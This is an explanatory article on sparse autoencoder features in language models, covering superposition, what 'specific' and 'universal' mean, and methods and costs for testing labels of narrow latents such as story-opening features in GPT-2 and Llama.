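# Labelling Very Specific Sparse Autoencoder Features and Matching Them Across Models

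## What sparse autoencoder features are, and what "specific" and "universal" mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts, called features, that people can describe in words. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A single SAE yields from a few hundred to tens of millions of features. Some are broad, such as one that is active on text in Arabic script, and others are very narrow. For example, SAEs for GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019) and Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, 2024) both contain features that respond to story openings such as "Once upon a time".

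Labelling such a component takes time or computation. Whether the label is worth making, and whether it still holds in a different model, depends on what the component is and on what people mean by "specific" and "universal", since both words have several meanings in this literature.

### Tokens, activations and mixed neurons

A language model receives text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and predicts the next token at each position. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers, called its activations. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers all update one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model gives tokens with higher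 logits a higher probability of coming next.

A neuron is one of the intermediate values that a layer computes. Many neurons stand for more than one thing, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a one-layer transformer, describes one that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. Olah and colleagues pointed out that polysemantic neurons make a network hard to read, because the one weight from a neuron with five meanings to another with five stands for 25 possible relations.

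The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂, which is 1 when only the first is present and −1 when only the second is. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, can recover both features from h and −h. It fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, that happens on one input in 10,000. A purely linear readout does much worse, explaining only half of each feature's variance however rare the two become. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely present, such as one for a stock phrase.

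Neurons can respond to a mix of features for other reasons too. Shi and colleagues note that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues considered a single on-off neuron with four mutually exclusive inputs, each with its own correct next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one input and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron. This mixing makes neurons a poor unit of description, so researchers look instead for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

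### How the autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and produces a longer list z of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The decoder uses that list to rebuild the original vector:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training sets the matrix E, the offsets b and c, and the vectors d₁ to dₘ. Each number zᵢ, together with its vector dᵢ, makes up one latent. The number gives the latent's activation on the current token, and the vector, usually scaled to length 1, is its decoder direction. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and m is its width. Because m exceeds the length of x, many different combinations could rebuild the same vector. The training loss favours those that use little activation:

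loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as L1, and λ sets its weight.

Take x = (3, 2) and three latents with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder take the dot product of x with each direction and subtract 0.1, and let c be zero. The results are 2.9, 1.9 and −3.5, and the ReLU turns the last into 0. Two latents are active, and the reconstruction is 2.9d₁ + 1.9d₂ = (2.9, 1.9). With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.02 for the error plus 0.96 for the penalty, or 0.98. A perfect reconstruction, with activations of 3 and 2, would have a higher loss of 1.00. The penalty makes the loss lower when activations are slightly too small, which is a known defect of this design.

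TopK SAEs avoid the defect by dropping the penalty. They keep the k largest encoder outputs for each token and set the rest to zero. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes this as choosing K vectors from the dictionary and taking their weighted sum. In the example, without the subtraction of 0.1, k = 2 rebuilds (3, 2) exactly, while k = 1 gives (3, 0) and a squared error of 4. A third design, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes anything below it. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma models and TopK SAEs for Qwen and Llama. The choice affects what "active" means, because a JumpReLU latent only has to pass its own threshold, while a TopK latent has to be among the k largest for that token.

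The width of a dictionary, meaning its number of latents, ranges from hundreds to tens of millions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents never activated on a sample of ten million tokens.

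### A latent belongs to the tool, a feature to the model

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, reserve "latent" for the learned encoder-decoder component and "feature" for a property of the model's representations or behaviour that such components may capture. Much of the literature uses the terms more loosely. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues both call the SAE's own units features, and *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs for discovery, uses "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably. Calling latents features implies that each one captures a separate feature. But researchers choose a dictionary's width before training, and, as Shi and colleagues repeat from the documentation of a large public SAE release, 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

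Tidy activating examples are weak evidence that a model represents anything, especially for narrow latents. When Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their trained transformer and fitted an SAE to the result, they still found many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". The label "active on the word 'span'" would have described such a latent correctly, even though the shuffled network had not learned to use it. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) discusses other researchers' similar finding that SAEs fitted to randomly initialised transformers yield readable latents, mostly simple ones that follow particular tokens.

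Better evidence comes from a latent's effects on the model's output. SAE training uses only the activations at one place in the model, so effects later in the model provide an independent check. If subtracting a latent's contribution from the activations changes the model's predictions in the way the label implies, the latent has captured something the model uses. Shi and colleagues rank such claims on six levels. Decoding a property from the activations is near the bottom, recovering its actual direction is higher, and changing behaviour by intervening on it is higher still. The top level is an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to.

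### Four measurements

Activation density is the share of tokens on which a latent has a nonzero activation. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some latents are active on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens. Narrow latents are active on far fewer than 1%. But a latent with very low density doesn't necessarily have a narrow meaning. In one of their SAEs, Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents active on about one token in ten million. Almost none were interpretable, and they appeared to be an artefact of SAE training.

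A latent's promoted tokens are the next tokens whose scores (logits) its decoder direction raises most. Researchers estimate them by multiplying that direction by the weights that lead to the logits. This approximation is good in a one-layer model but rougher when there are more layers between the latent and the logits.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

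Pearson correlation compares two lists of numbers, here the activations of two latents on the same tokens. It is the cosine similarity of the lists after subtracting each list's mean from its entries. A value of 1 means the two activations rise and fall together in exact proportion.

Two latents can be compared by the cosine between their decoder directions or by the correlation between their activations. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that the two measures can disagree completely, using a version of the activation measure that does not subtract the means. Two latents can add the same direction but never be active on the same text, or always be active together but add perpendicular directions. The cosine also requires both directions to lie in the same space, as they do for two SAEs on one layer of one model. Separately trained models each have their own coordinates, so a raw cosine between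 directions from different models has no clear meaning.

### What "specific" can mean

A latent may be specific in that few texts activate it. The Arabic-script latent in Bricken and colleagues' study is specific in this way, because Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active but only 0.13% of the training tokens. Yet the latent covers text in several languages and on any subject.

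Firing on only one exact string is a different property from firing rarely. Small dictionaries contain latents that fire on every instance of a single token and on nothing else, and a latent like this for the token "the" fires often.

"Specific" can also describe a latent's output, meaning that the latent promotes one particular continuation. One of Bricken and colleagues' latents promotes the "19" in "COVID-19". Another, active on "the" in mathematical prose, is less specific in this sense because it promotes many related nouns, including "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem".

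One latent can fit all of these meanings. The same study has a latent for "pone", the abbreviation of a journal name in citation codes such as "@pone.0082392". It is active on 0.02% of tokens, almost always on that string (occasionally on the codes of two sister journals), and the only token it clearly promotes is the full stop that follows. "Narrow latent" is a reasonable name for anything active on a very small and tightly related set of texts, but a label such as "story opening" or "journal code" doesn't specify the exact string or its continuation.

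Interpretability papers also use "specificity" to mean reliability. Templeton and colleagues call a latent specific if the relevant concept is reliably present whenever the latent is active, so even a very broad latent can be specific in this sense. Sensitivity is the converse, meaning that the latent is active whenever the concept is present. The Arabic-script latent is reliable at high activations, where 98% of its tokens are Arabic, but not at the lowest, where 25% are. It also isn't fully sensitive, since it doesn't activate on the common prefix "al-", which a different latent picks up.

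### What "universal" can mean

The weakest claim of universality is that a latent recurs when researchers retrain the SAE on the same model with a different seed, which sets the random starting point of training. Even this claim often fails. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose (2025) found SAEs differing only in their seed shared as few as 30% of their latents. Because the model is unchanged, this kind of recurrence is mainly evidence about the SAE. A latent that doesn't reappear may still reflect a real feature that the second SAE divided up differently.

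A stronger claim is that the same features appear in separate training runs of one architecture. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on the same dataset with different seeds, fitted an SAE to each, and matched every latent in the first SAE to its most correlated latent in the second. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched in the same way. They called agreement between such models "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". A low correlation could mean either that the second transformer lacks the feature or that its SAE divided the feature differently among its latents.

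The "pone" latent shows how the choice of similarity measure can mislead. Its activations correlate at 0.98 with those of its partner in the other transformer, but the two latents' scores across the whole vocabulary correlate negatively. The full stop scores high in both, while the other tokens' scores reflect only interference from other features. When a latent has one important continuation, a correlation over the whole vocabulary is almost entirely noise.

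For reusing a label, the most important kind of universality is recurrence across model families, which may differ in developer, training text, size and tokenizer. Evidence described as cross-model is often narrower. Lan and colleagues compared SAEs from Pythia, Gemma and Llama models, but only within each family, because their pairing method needed both models to split text into the same tokens. Results on circuits, the connected parts of a model that carry out a task, give some reason for caution. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* reports that, in models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, the circuit was highly consistent within the Qwen family but qualitatively different in other families, despite similar behaviour on the task. The study looked at attention heads, which move information between tokens, so it is only indirect evidence about SAE latents.

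### The universality hypothesis

These comparisons draw on a conjecture by Olah and colleagues: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. For example, they had found curve detectors in four different image networks. They suggested that if the strongest version were true, researchers could compile a periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in each new model.

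In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguished two forms of universality. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share common principles but each implements them through somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. To test these claims, they trained small networks to combine two elements of a finite group, a task that includes addition modulo 113 and the composition of permutations. The networks consistently learned the same general method, which was to convert the two inputs into matrices, multiply them and read the answer off the product. But a group offers several suitable families of matrices, and networks from different runs varied in which families they used, how many they used and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai, Chan and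 Nanda took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Those networks were tiny and the task was algebra, so the result does not show what happens in language models. Shared training text may well lead separate models to learn the same common phrases.

Lan and colleagues propose another weaker form of universality, in which individual latents may differ between models but the spaces they span have a similar geometry, up to a rotation or a comparable transformation. They found this similarity in their experiments, mainly in middle layers. It would help with mapping a direction from one model to another, but it does not show that the second model has a latent for "Once upon a time". Under strong universality, a label for that phrase could apply to any similarly trained model once someone had found the right latent, whereas under either weaker form someone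 has to check each phrase in each model.

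## Finding out what a narrow latent does and testing its label

Neuronpedia, a public website, displays the latents of many released SAEs. For each latent, it shows a label written by a language model, the activation density, and the ten tokens that the decoder direction promotes most. Five of its latents, one from GPT-2 small and four from Llama 3.1 8B, have labels about story openings.

| Latent | Label (shortened) | Density | Some of its ten most promoted tokens |
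|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 1, no. 2150 | the phrase "Once upon a time" | 0.013% | " Upon", "xus", "chwitz" |
| Llama, layer 17, no. 77341 | "Once" and references to storytelling | 0.006% | "ffa", " Upon", "upon", " upon" |
| Llama, layer 17, no. 82617 | the beginning of a story or narrative | 0.013% | " humble", " when", " with" |
| Llama, layer 27, no. 1645 | fairy-tale themes with "Once Upon a Time" | 0.011% | "ROID", " fond", " childhood" |
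| Llama, layer 31, no. 10136 | "Once Upon A Time" or variations of it | 0.006% | "ool", " Hi", " Morrison" |

A token that starts with a space begins a new word. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 31 is the last of Llama's 32.

### Where the labels fit the promoted tokens

The labels come from texts on which the latent is active, and the promoted tokens come from the decoder direction alone, so agreement between them is some evidence for both. Latent 2150's top token is " Upon", with a score of 0.89. That token is unlikely to rank first by chance in a vocabulary of about 50,000. But "xus" is close behind at 0.87, and neither it nor the other eight tokens in the top ten have anything to do with stories. The lower-case " upon", which continues the phrase in ordinary text, isn't in the top ten.

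Latent 2150 also has two labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as responding to sequences of events that start with "Once", while GPT-4o mini named the exact phrase. "Once the rain stopped, we left" would fit the first label but not the second.

Neuronpedia's list for Llama's latent 77341 has three spellings of "upon", which fits its label well. A direction that raises one spelling tends to raise the others, so they count for little more than one piece of evidence. Their scores are also only 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as those of "ffa" and "green". (Scores depend on the scale of each model's and each SAE's weights, so 0.07 in Llama isn't necessarily weaker than 0.89 in GPT-2.)

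Latent 82617 is in the same dictionary, but Neuronpedia lists " humble", " when" and " with" among its promoted tokens. These suggest phrases like "from humble beginnings" and "it all started when", so the label may be right even if the latent is unrelated to "Once upon a time". Neuronpedia's list for latent 1645 contains some unrelated fragments, along with " fond", " Fond" and " childhood", which suggest reminiscence more than fairy tales. Latent 10136 has one of the most specific labels of the five, but none of the tokens Neuronpedia lists for it fit that label.

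### Why the layer matters

A latent's list of promoted tokens leaves out the effects of later layers. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measured how often such lists are coherent at different depths. A latent passed if its ten most promoted tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings (the vectors the model uses for tokens) and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents passed in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. The cut-offs were medians from layer 20, so the trend is more informative than the exact percentages.

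Latent 2150's " Upon" may also be the token the latent is active on, as in the title "Once Upon a Time", rather than a token it predicts. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens, so a direction that detects an input token can look like one that predicts an output token. In two Gemma models that also use one matrix for both, Liu and Deng found coherent lists in the earliest layers as well as the late ones. Latent 2150 comes from the residual stream after a single layer, where much of the vector still reflects the current token.

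Neither explanation applies to latent 10136. It comes from the output of Llama's last layer, after which only a normalisation step and the final matrix remain. The tokens it promotes therefore show nearly all of its effect, so even if the label is right about the latent's inputs, it doesn't describe what the latent does.

### Reading the examples

Finding out more requires running the model. Riggs (2023) did this by hand for one latent from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. The example is still a good guide, even though later SAEs are far larger.

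Riggs began with the examples that most strongly activated the latent in 500,000 tokens of text. These were dollar signs that open a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language that marks both ends of a formula with a dollar sign. The latent was not active on the closing signs. For a story-opening latent, the top examples should show whether it activates on "Once", "time" or the comma afterwards, which none of the five labels specifies.

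Finding enough examples of a rare latent's activity takes a large sample of text. Neuronpedia's dashboards use 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 3,145,728 tokens. A latent with a density of 0.013% is active on about 409 of those tokens, and one with a density of 0.006% on about 189. If the second latent is active on all four tokens of "Once upon a time", those 189 tokens come from fewer than 50 occurrences of the phrase.

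Sometimes a latent doesn't activate on any token in a sample. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) took 1,850 such latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and wrote prompts based on the tokens that each latent promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the latents from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from the outputs of the model's MLP layers (the layers that contain its neurons).

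The next step is to sample the whole range of activations, preferably before settling on a label. Riggs drew examples from successive bands of activation. Most were still LaTeX, but the latent also activated at 0.14 on the dollar sign in "$ 100 billion tariff", compared with about 5 on the strongest examples.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* named one of Claude 3 Sonnet's latents after the Golden Gate Bridge. The post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming latents after their strongest examples. It estimates that fewer than 10% of this latent's activations are strong enough for the name to fit, and that the median activation is on text irrelevant to the bridge. This matters little to someone who amplifies the latent far beyond its normal range, because the name only has to fit the strong activations. But someone who used a "code error" latent as an alarm would get a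 false alarm from every weak activation on correct code.

A commenter argues in reply that strong activations should count for more, because removing weak ones does less damage to the model's predictions, and suggests dividing the total activation on matching text by the total activation on all text. Suppose a latent has an activation of 50 on one matching token and 2 on each of nine others. The label fits 10% of the active tokens but accounts for 50/68, or 74%, of the activation. Both figures are worth reporting, since the first is more useful for judging the latent as an alarm and the second for describing its main effect.

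### Deleting context and removing the latent

Examples show what tends to accompany an activation, but not which parts of the text cause it. Riggs deleted the earlier tokens one at a time and reran the model each time. Deleting an earlier ")$" lowered the activation on the final dollar sign from 5 to 3.5. Deleting words such as "let" and "where" had a similar effect, while deleting an equals sign changed the activation by only 0.08. The activation evidently depended on the mathematical context as well as the dollar sign.

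If a story-opening latent is active on "time" in "Once upon a time", the same test can show whether it depends on the whole phrase. If deleting "Once" doesn't change the activation, then "upon a time", or perhaps just "a time", is enough, and the label should be shorter. Deletion leaves odd text, so it helps to also replace "Once" with another word and check whether the result agrees.

These checks concern the latent's input. To check its effect on the output, researchers subtract the latent's contribution, zᵢdᵢ, and compare the model's predictions with and without it. When Riggs did this, only the predictions for LaTeX-related tokens changed, some for the better and some for the worse. Yet the tokens the latent promoted had looked meaningless, and so had the tokens whose scores changed most after the subtraction. A latent with an unreadable token list, like latent 10136, may therefore still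 have a consistent effect, although in Riggs's case several later layers could still act on the contribution.

The expected effect of the subtraction depends on where the latent is active. If it is active on "Once", removing it should make " upon" less likely. If it is active on "time", removing it should affect the prediction of whatever usually comes next, such as a comma or "there".

Subtracting almost any vector has some effect, so the effect of removing a latent needs a comparison. Liu and Deng compared pairs of latents from the same layer that were active at the same position and had contributions of equal size. One latent in each pair promoted a coherent set of tokens and the other did not. Removing the coherent latent changed the score of its top token more in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the coherent latents, against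 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested SAEs in which either the directions or the activation patterns were constrained to random values. These scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on a causal editing test, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Readable labels and successful edits can therefore come from an SAE that has learned very little. A latent's effect is more convincing if random directions of the same size don't reproduce it.

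### Near misses

The last step is to write texts that almost fit the label. Riggs found that adding the word "sold" sharply reduced the activation on the dollar sign. Riggs then put every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, in front of " for all $". The tokens that reduced the activation most were about money, as expected if the latent separates mathematics from prices.

A few short texts can distinguish between three possible labels for a story-opening latent. "Once upon a midnight" is the opening of Poe's "The Raven", and "Es war einmal" is the usual opening of a German fairy tale.

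| Test text | Active if the label is "the word 'Once'" | Active if it is "the phrase 'Once upon a time'" | Active if it is "the beginning of a story" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once the rain stopped, we left. | yes | no | no |
| Once upon a midnight | yes | no | yes |
| Long ago, in a small village | no | no | yes |
| Es war einmal | no | no | yes |
| Her essay on the words "Once upon a time" | yes | yes | no |

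The position of the activation also limits what a latent can detect. In GPT-2 and Llama, activations at one token can't depend on later tokens. "Once upon a time" and "Once upon a midnight" therefore produce identical activations on "Once", "upon" and "a", and can differ only on the last word. A latent that is active only on an opening "Once" is just as active when the text continues "the rain stopped", so it can't be a detector for "Once upon a time", even if most of its top examples are fairy tales.

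The opposite failure is a latent that stays inactive on texts it should respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model 15 activating examples for each latent, asked for ten similar texts and counted how many activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with labels that scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poorly matched texts don't explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the original examples, almost the same share as for real activating texts (83%). Average sensitivity, the share of new texts that activated the latent, was lower in wider SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

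The study left out latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens. The five story-opening latents would probably pass that filter, since even a density of 0.006% gives about 120 active tokens. The results don't cover much rarer latents.

Paraphrasing is a harsher test. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), a study of TopK SAEs, rare latents that were active on a text were still active on 69% of its paraphrases. They were also active on 45% of the paraphrases of unrelated texts, so only part of the 69% reflects meaning. A latent that detects an exact phrase should be inactive when the phrase is reworded. If a latent is inactive on "Long ago", that is evidence against the label "beginning of a story" but supports the label "Once upon a time".

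### Automatic labels and detection scores

Nobody can work through millions of latents this way, so most published labels are automatic. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical method in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded the latents' activations on ten million tokens. For each latent, they gave 40 extracts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, to Llama 3.1 70B and prompted it for a short description of what the extracts had in common.

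The choice of extracts changes the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples, the labels were concise and specific but didn't fit weaker activations. Examples from the whole range of activations produced broader labels, some of them vague. Latent 2150's two labels differ in a similar way, but the cause may be the choice of labelling model.

Paulo and colleagues test labels with detection scoring. They give a second language model the label and a mixture of texts, and ask which texts activate the latent. For each latent, they use 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 texts that don't activate it. In a related test, called fuzzing, the second model sees texts with particular tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. A label that names the right token but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly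 on detection.

EleutherAI, a research group, explains the possible labelling errors using a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It covers every activation but also matches many texts on which the latent is inactive, so it has high recall (the share of activations that the label covers) and low precision (the share of matching texts on which the latent is active). The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, so it has high precision but misses the activations after "won't".

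A single detection score is also quite noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring with different text collections, random samples, labelling models and wordings. Detection was the most stable of the four scores they tried, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout. Even with detection, the ten best-scoring latents in one random sample hardly overlapped with the ten best in another sample of the same text, although the average over all latents stayed much the same. A high score for one story-opening latent is therefore weak evidence until it has been repeated on fresh samples.

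### Four scores instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, split the quality of a label into four scores. The first is clarity. A language model writes texts from the label alone, and the test compares their activations with those of random natural texts. If P is the share of pairs in which the written text has the higher activation, then

clarity = |2P − 1|

so winning 90% of the pairs gives a clarity of 0.8. Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts only. A language model rates how clearly each text expresses the label, and the test drops the doubtful cases and compares the rest.

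Purity measures whether strong activations occur only on texts that fit the label. It is calculated by ranking the rated texts by activation and averaging the precision over the possible cut-offs. A latent with two unrelated meanings has low purity if its label mentions only one of them.

Faithfulness concerns the output. The test sets the latent to various strengths while the model writes, and measures the share R of continuations that express the label:

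faithfulness = (highest R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of continuations that match the label when the latent is set to zero. If no other setting gives a higher share, faithfulness is zero. If 5% of continuations are about fairy tales at zero and 24% are at the best setting, faithfulness is (0.24 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or 0.2.

In one of the paper's examples, a latent responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but its label is just "belt". Natural texts that activate the latent contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high. Clarity is low because a model that writes texts from the label "belt" rarely produces the idiom. The label "Once" would probably fail in the same way for a story-opening latent that needs the full phrase.

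For an SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness, 0.60 for purity and 0.17 for faithfulness. With 65,000 latents, the averages fell to 0.29, 0.64, 0.56 and 0.13. Puri and colleagues suggest that wider dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes each one harder for the labelling model to describe. Improved prompts and text preparation raised clarity to 0.57 for the smaller SAE and 0.46 for the larger one, so the labelling method was responsible for some of the low clarity.

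### Labels for inputs and labels for outputs

Faithfulness was the lowest of the four scores, which is unsurprising when the labels come only from activating texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared such labels with two kinds based on the output, one summarising the promoted tokens and the other summarising the tokens whose scores change most when the latent is amplified. They used SAEs for GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

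Labels from activating texts better predicted which new sentences would activate a latent, while output-based labels better identified text that the model had written with the latent amplified. The differences were often 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined all three sources generally did best on both tests. Labels based on promoted tokens were weakest for early layers, as expected from Liu and Deng's results.

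The input and output halves of a label can differ considerably. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that was active on text about business competition and promoted the idea of war. Together these make sense as "trade war" or "bidding war", which neither half would suggest alone. In a sample of 100 latents from Gemma, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41 and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, either the descriptions complemented each other or one was more general than the other.

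Latent 1645 may be a case of this kind, activating on "Once Upon a Time" and making text about fond memories more likely. That would explain its promoted tokens, but we could confirm it only by removing or amplifying the latent. A complete label for such a latent would give the token it is active on, the context it needs and the continuation it makes more likely.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels latents without using activating texts. The method inserts a latent's decoder direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe that direction in words. It also worked on latents it had not seen in training. This avoids the search for rare examples, but the descriptions still need testing.

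### Why a balanced test misleads for rare latents

Detection tests often use about as many activating texts as inactive ones. If a label matches 95% of the activating texts in such a test and 5% of the inactive ones, about 95% of the texts it matches are activating.

In a million ordinary tokens, a latent with a density of 0.013% is active on only 130. The same label correctly flags about 124 of these, but it also flags 5% of the other 999,870, which is about 49,994 false alarms. The latent is therefore active on only about one in 400 flagged tokens. At a density of 0.006%, the figure is about one in 880.

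Detection works on whole passages, where the problem is smaller but still serious. If every active token falls in a different 32-token passage, a density of 0.013% means about 0.4% of passages are active. With the same error rates, about one in 14 flagged passages is actually active.

The false-alarm rate would have to be no higher than about 0.012%, or one in 8,000, for at least half of the flagged tokens to be correct at a base rate of 0.013%. A test with 100 inactive texts can't measure a rate that low. Zero false alarms in 100 texts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.012% would take about 24,000 inactive examples with no false alarms.

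The choice of score can also hide the problem. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores by randomly doubling the number of inputs that a correct label flags, which should lower a good score. For a latent with a density of 0.013%, doubling the flags of a perfect label makes half of them wrong. Yet balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive cases, falls only from 100% to 99.99%, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, falls from 1 to 0.67.

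Pearson correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve also passed, provided the inputs were a fair sample. Correlation failed when half of the inputs came from the strongest activations, a common shortcut. Scores that rely on texts written from the label, such as FADE's clarity, can't detect a label that is too narrow, because the language model never writes the cases that the label leaves out.

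One remedy is to use inactive texts that are harder to tell apart from active ones. Random passages rarely contain anything like a story opening, so a scorer can rule them out even with a vague label. EleutherAI proposes taking counterexamples from texts that activate latents with similar decoder directions. For latent 77341, these might include other uses of "Once" or "upon". Its first attempt did not fully account for texts that activate both latents, so these need to be removed before scoring.

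A simpler check works for labels that name a fixed phrase. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests searching a large text collection for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and recording the latent's activation each time. For a latent labelled "Once upon a time", the same kind of search gives the share of the phrase's occurrences on which the latent is active. Going through the latent's active tokens in the same collection gives the share that belong to the phrase. Both shares are measured on text at its natural frequencies, and neither depends on a language model's judgement. A label such as "the beginning of a story" has no exact string to search for, so a person or a model still has to judge the examples.

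## Deciding whether a label is worth its cost

A person spending two minutes on each latent in a dictionary of 131,072 would need about 4,400 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so labelling a dictionary of that width at every layer would take about 140,000 hours. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, each label would cost $1 and the single dictionary about $131,000. Two minutes is too short for most of the tests in the previous section.

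### What automatic labels cost

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of their labelling method at $200 per million latents, which looks too low. Each label uses 40 extracts of 32 tokens, so a million latents need 1.28 billion tokens of examples. The same study's scoring costs imply a price of about 34 cents per million tokens for Llama 3.1 70B, which would bring the cost of the examples alone to about $435. Either way, labelling a dictionary of 131,072 latents costs less than $100.

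Scoring the labels costs much more. These are their estimates for 100,000 latents, with 100 test texts for each:

| Scoring method | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, one pass per text | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Simulation is an older method in which a language model predicts the latent's activation on every token. Another method, cheaper than any in the table, uses a small embedding model to turn the label and the texts into vectors, then checks whether the activating texts are closer to the label than the other texts are. It costs about $50 per 100,000 latents, but its scores agreed less with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.32, against 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing).

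These prices date from 2024, but the token counts behind them will stay useful for longer. Detection uses about 17,000 input tokens and 240 output tokens per latent. If input tokens cost p dollars per million, the input costs about 1.7p cents per latent, and the output adds a little more.

Labelling narrow latents also takes more text, and the choice of text matters. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens through Gemma 2 9B in blocks of 256 and found that 30% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,072 were active no more than 200 times. Half of those were never active. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 15% were active fewer than 200 times and 1% were never active. On the original text, about 10% of the latents in a dictionary of 16,000 were active fewer than 200 times.

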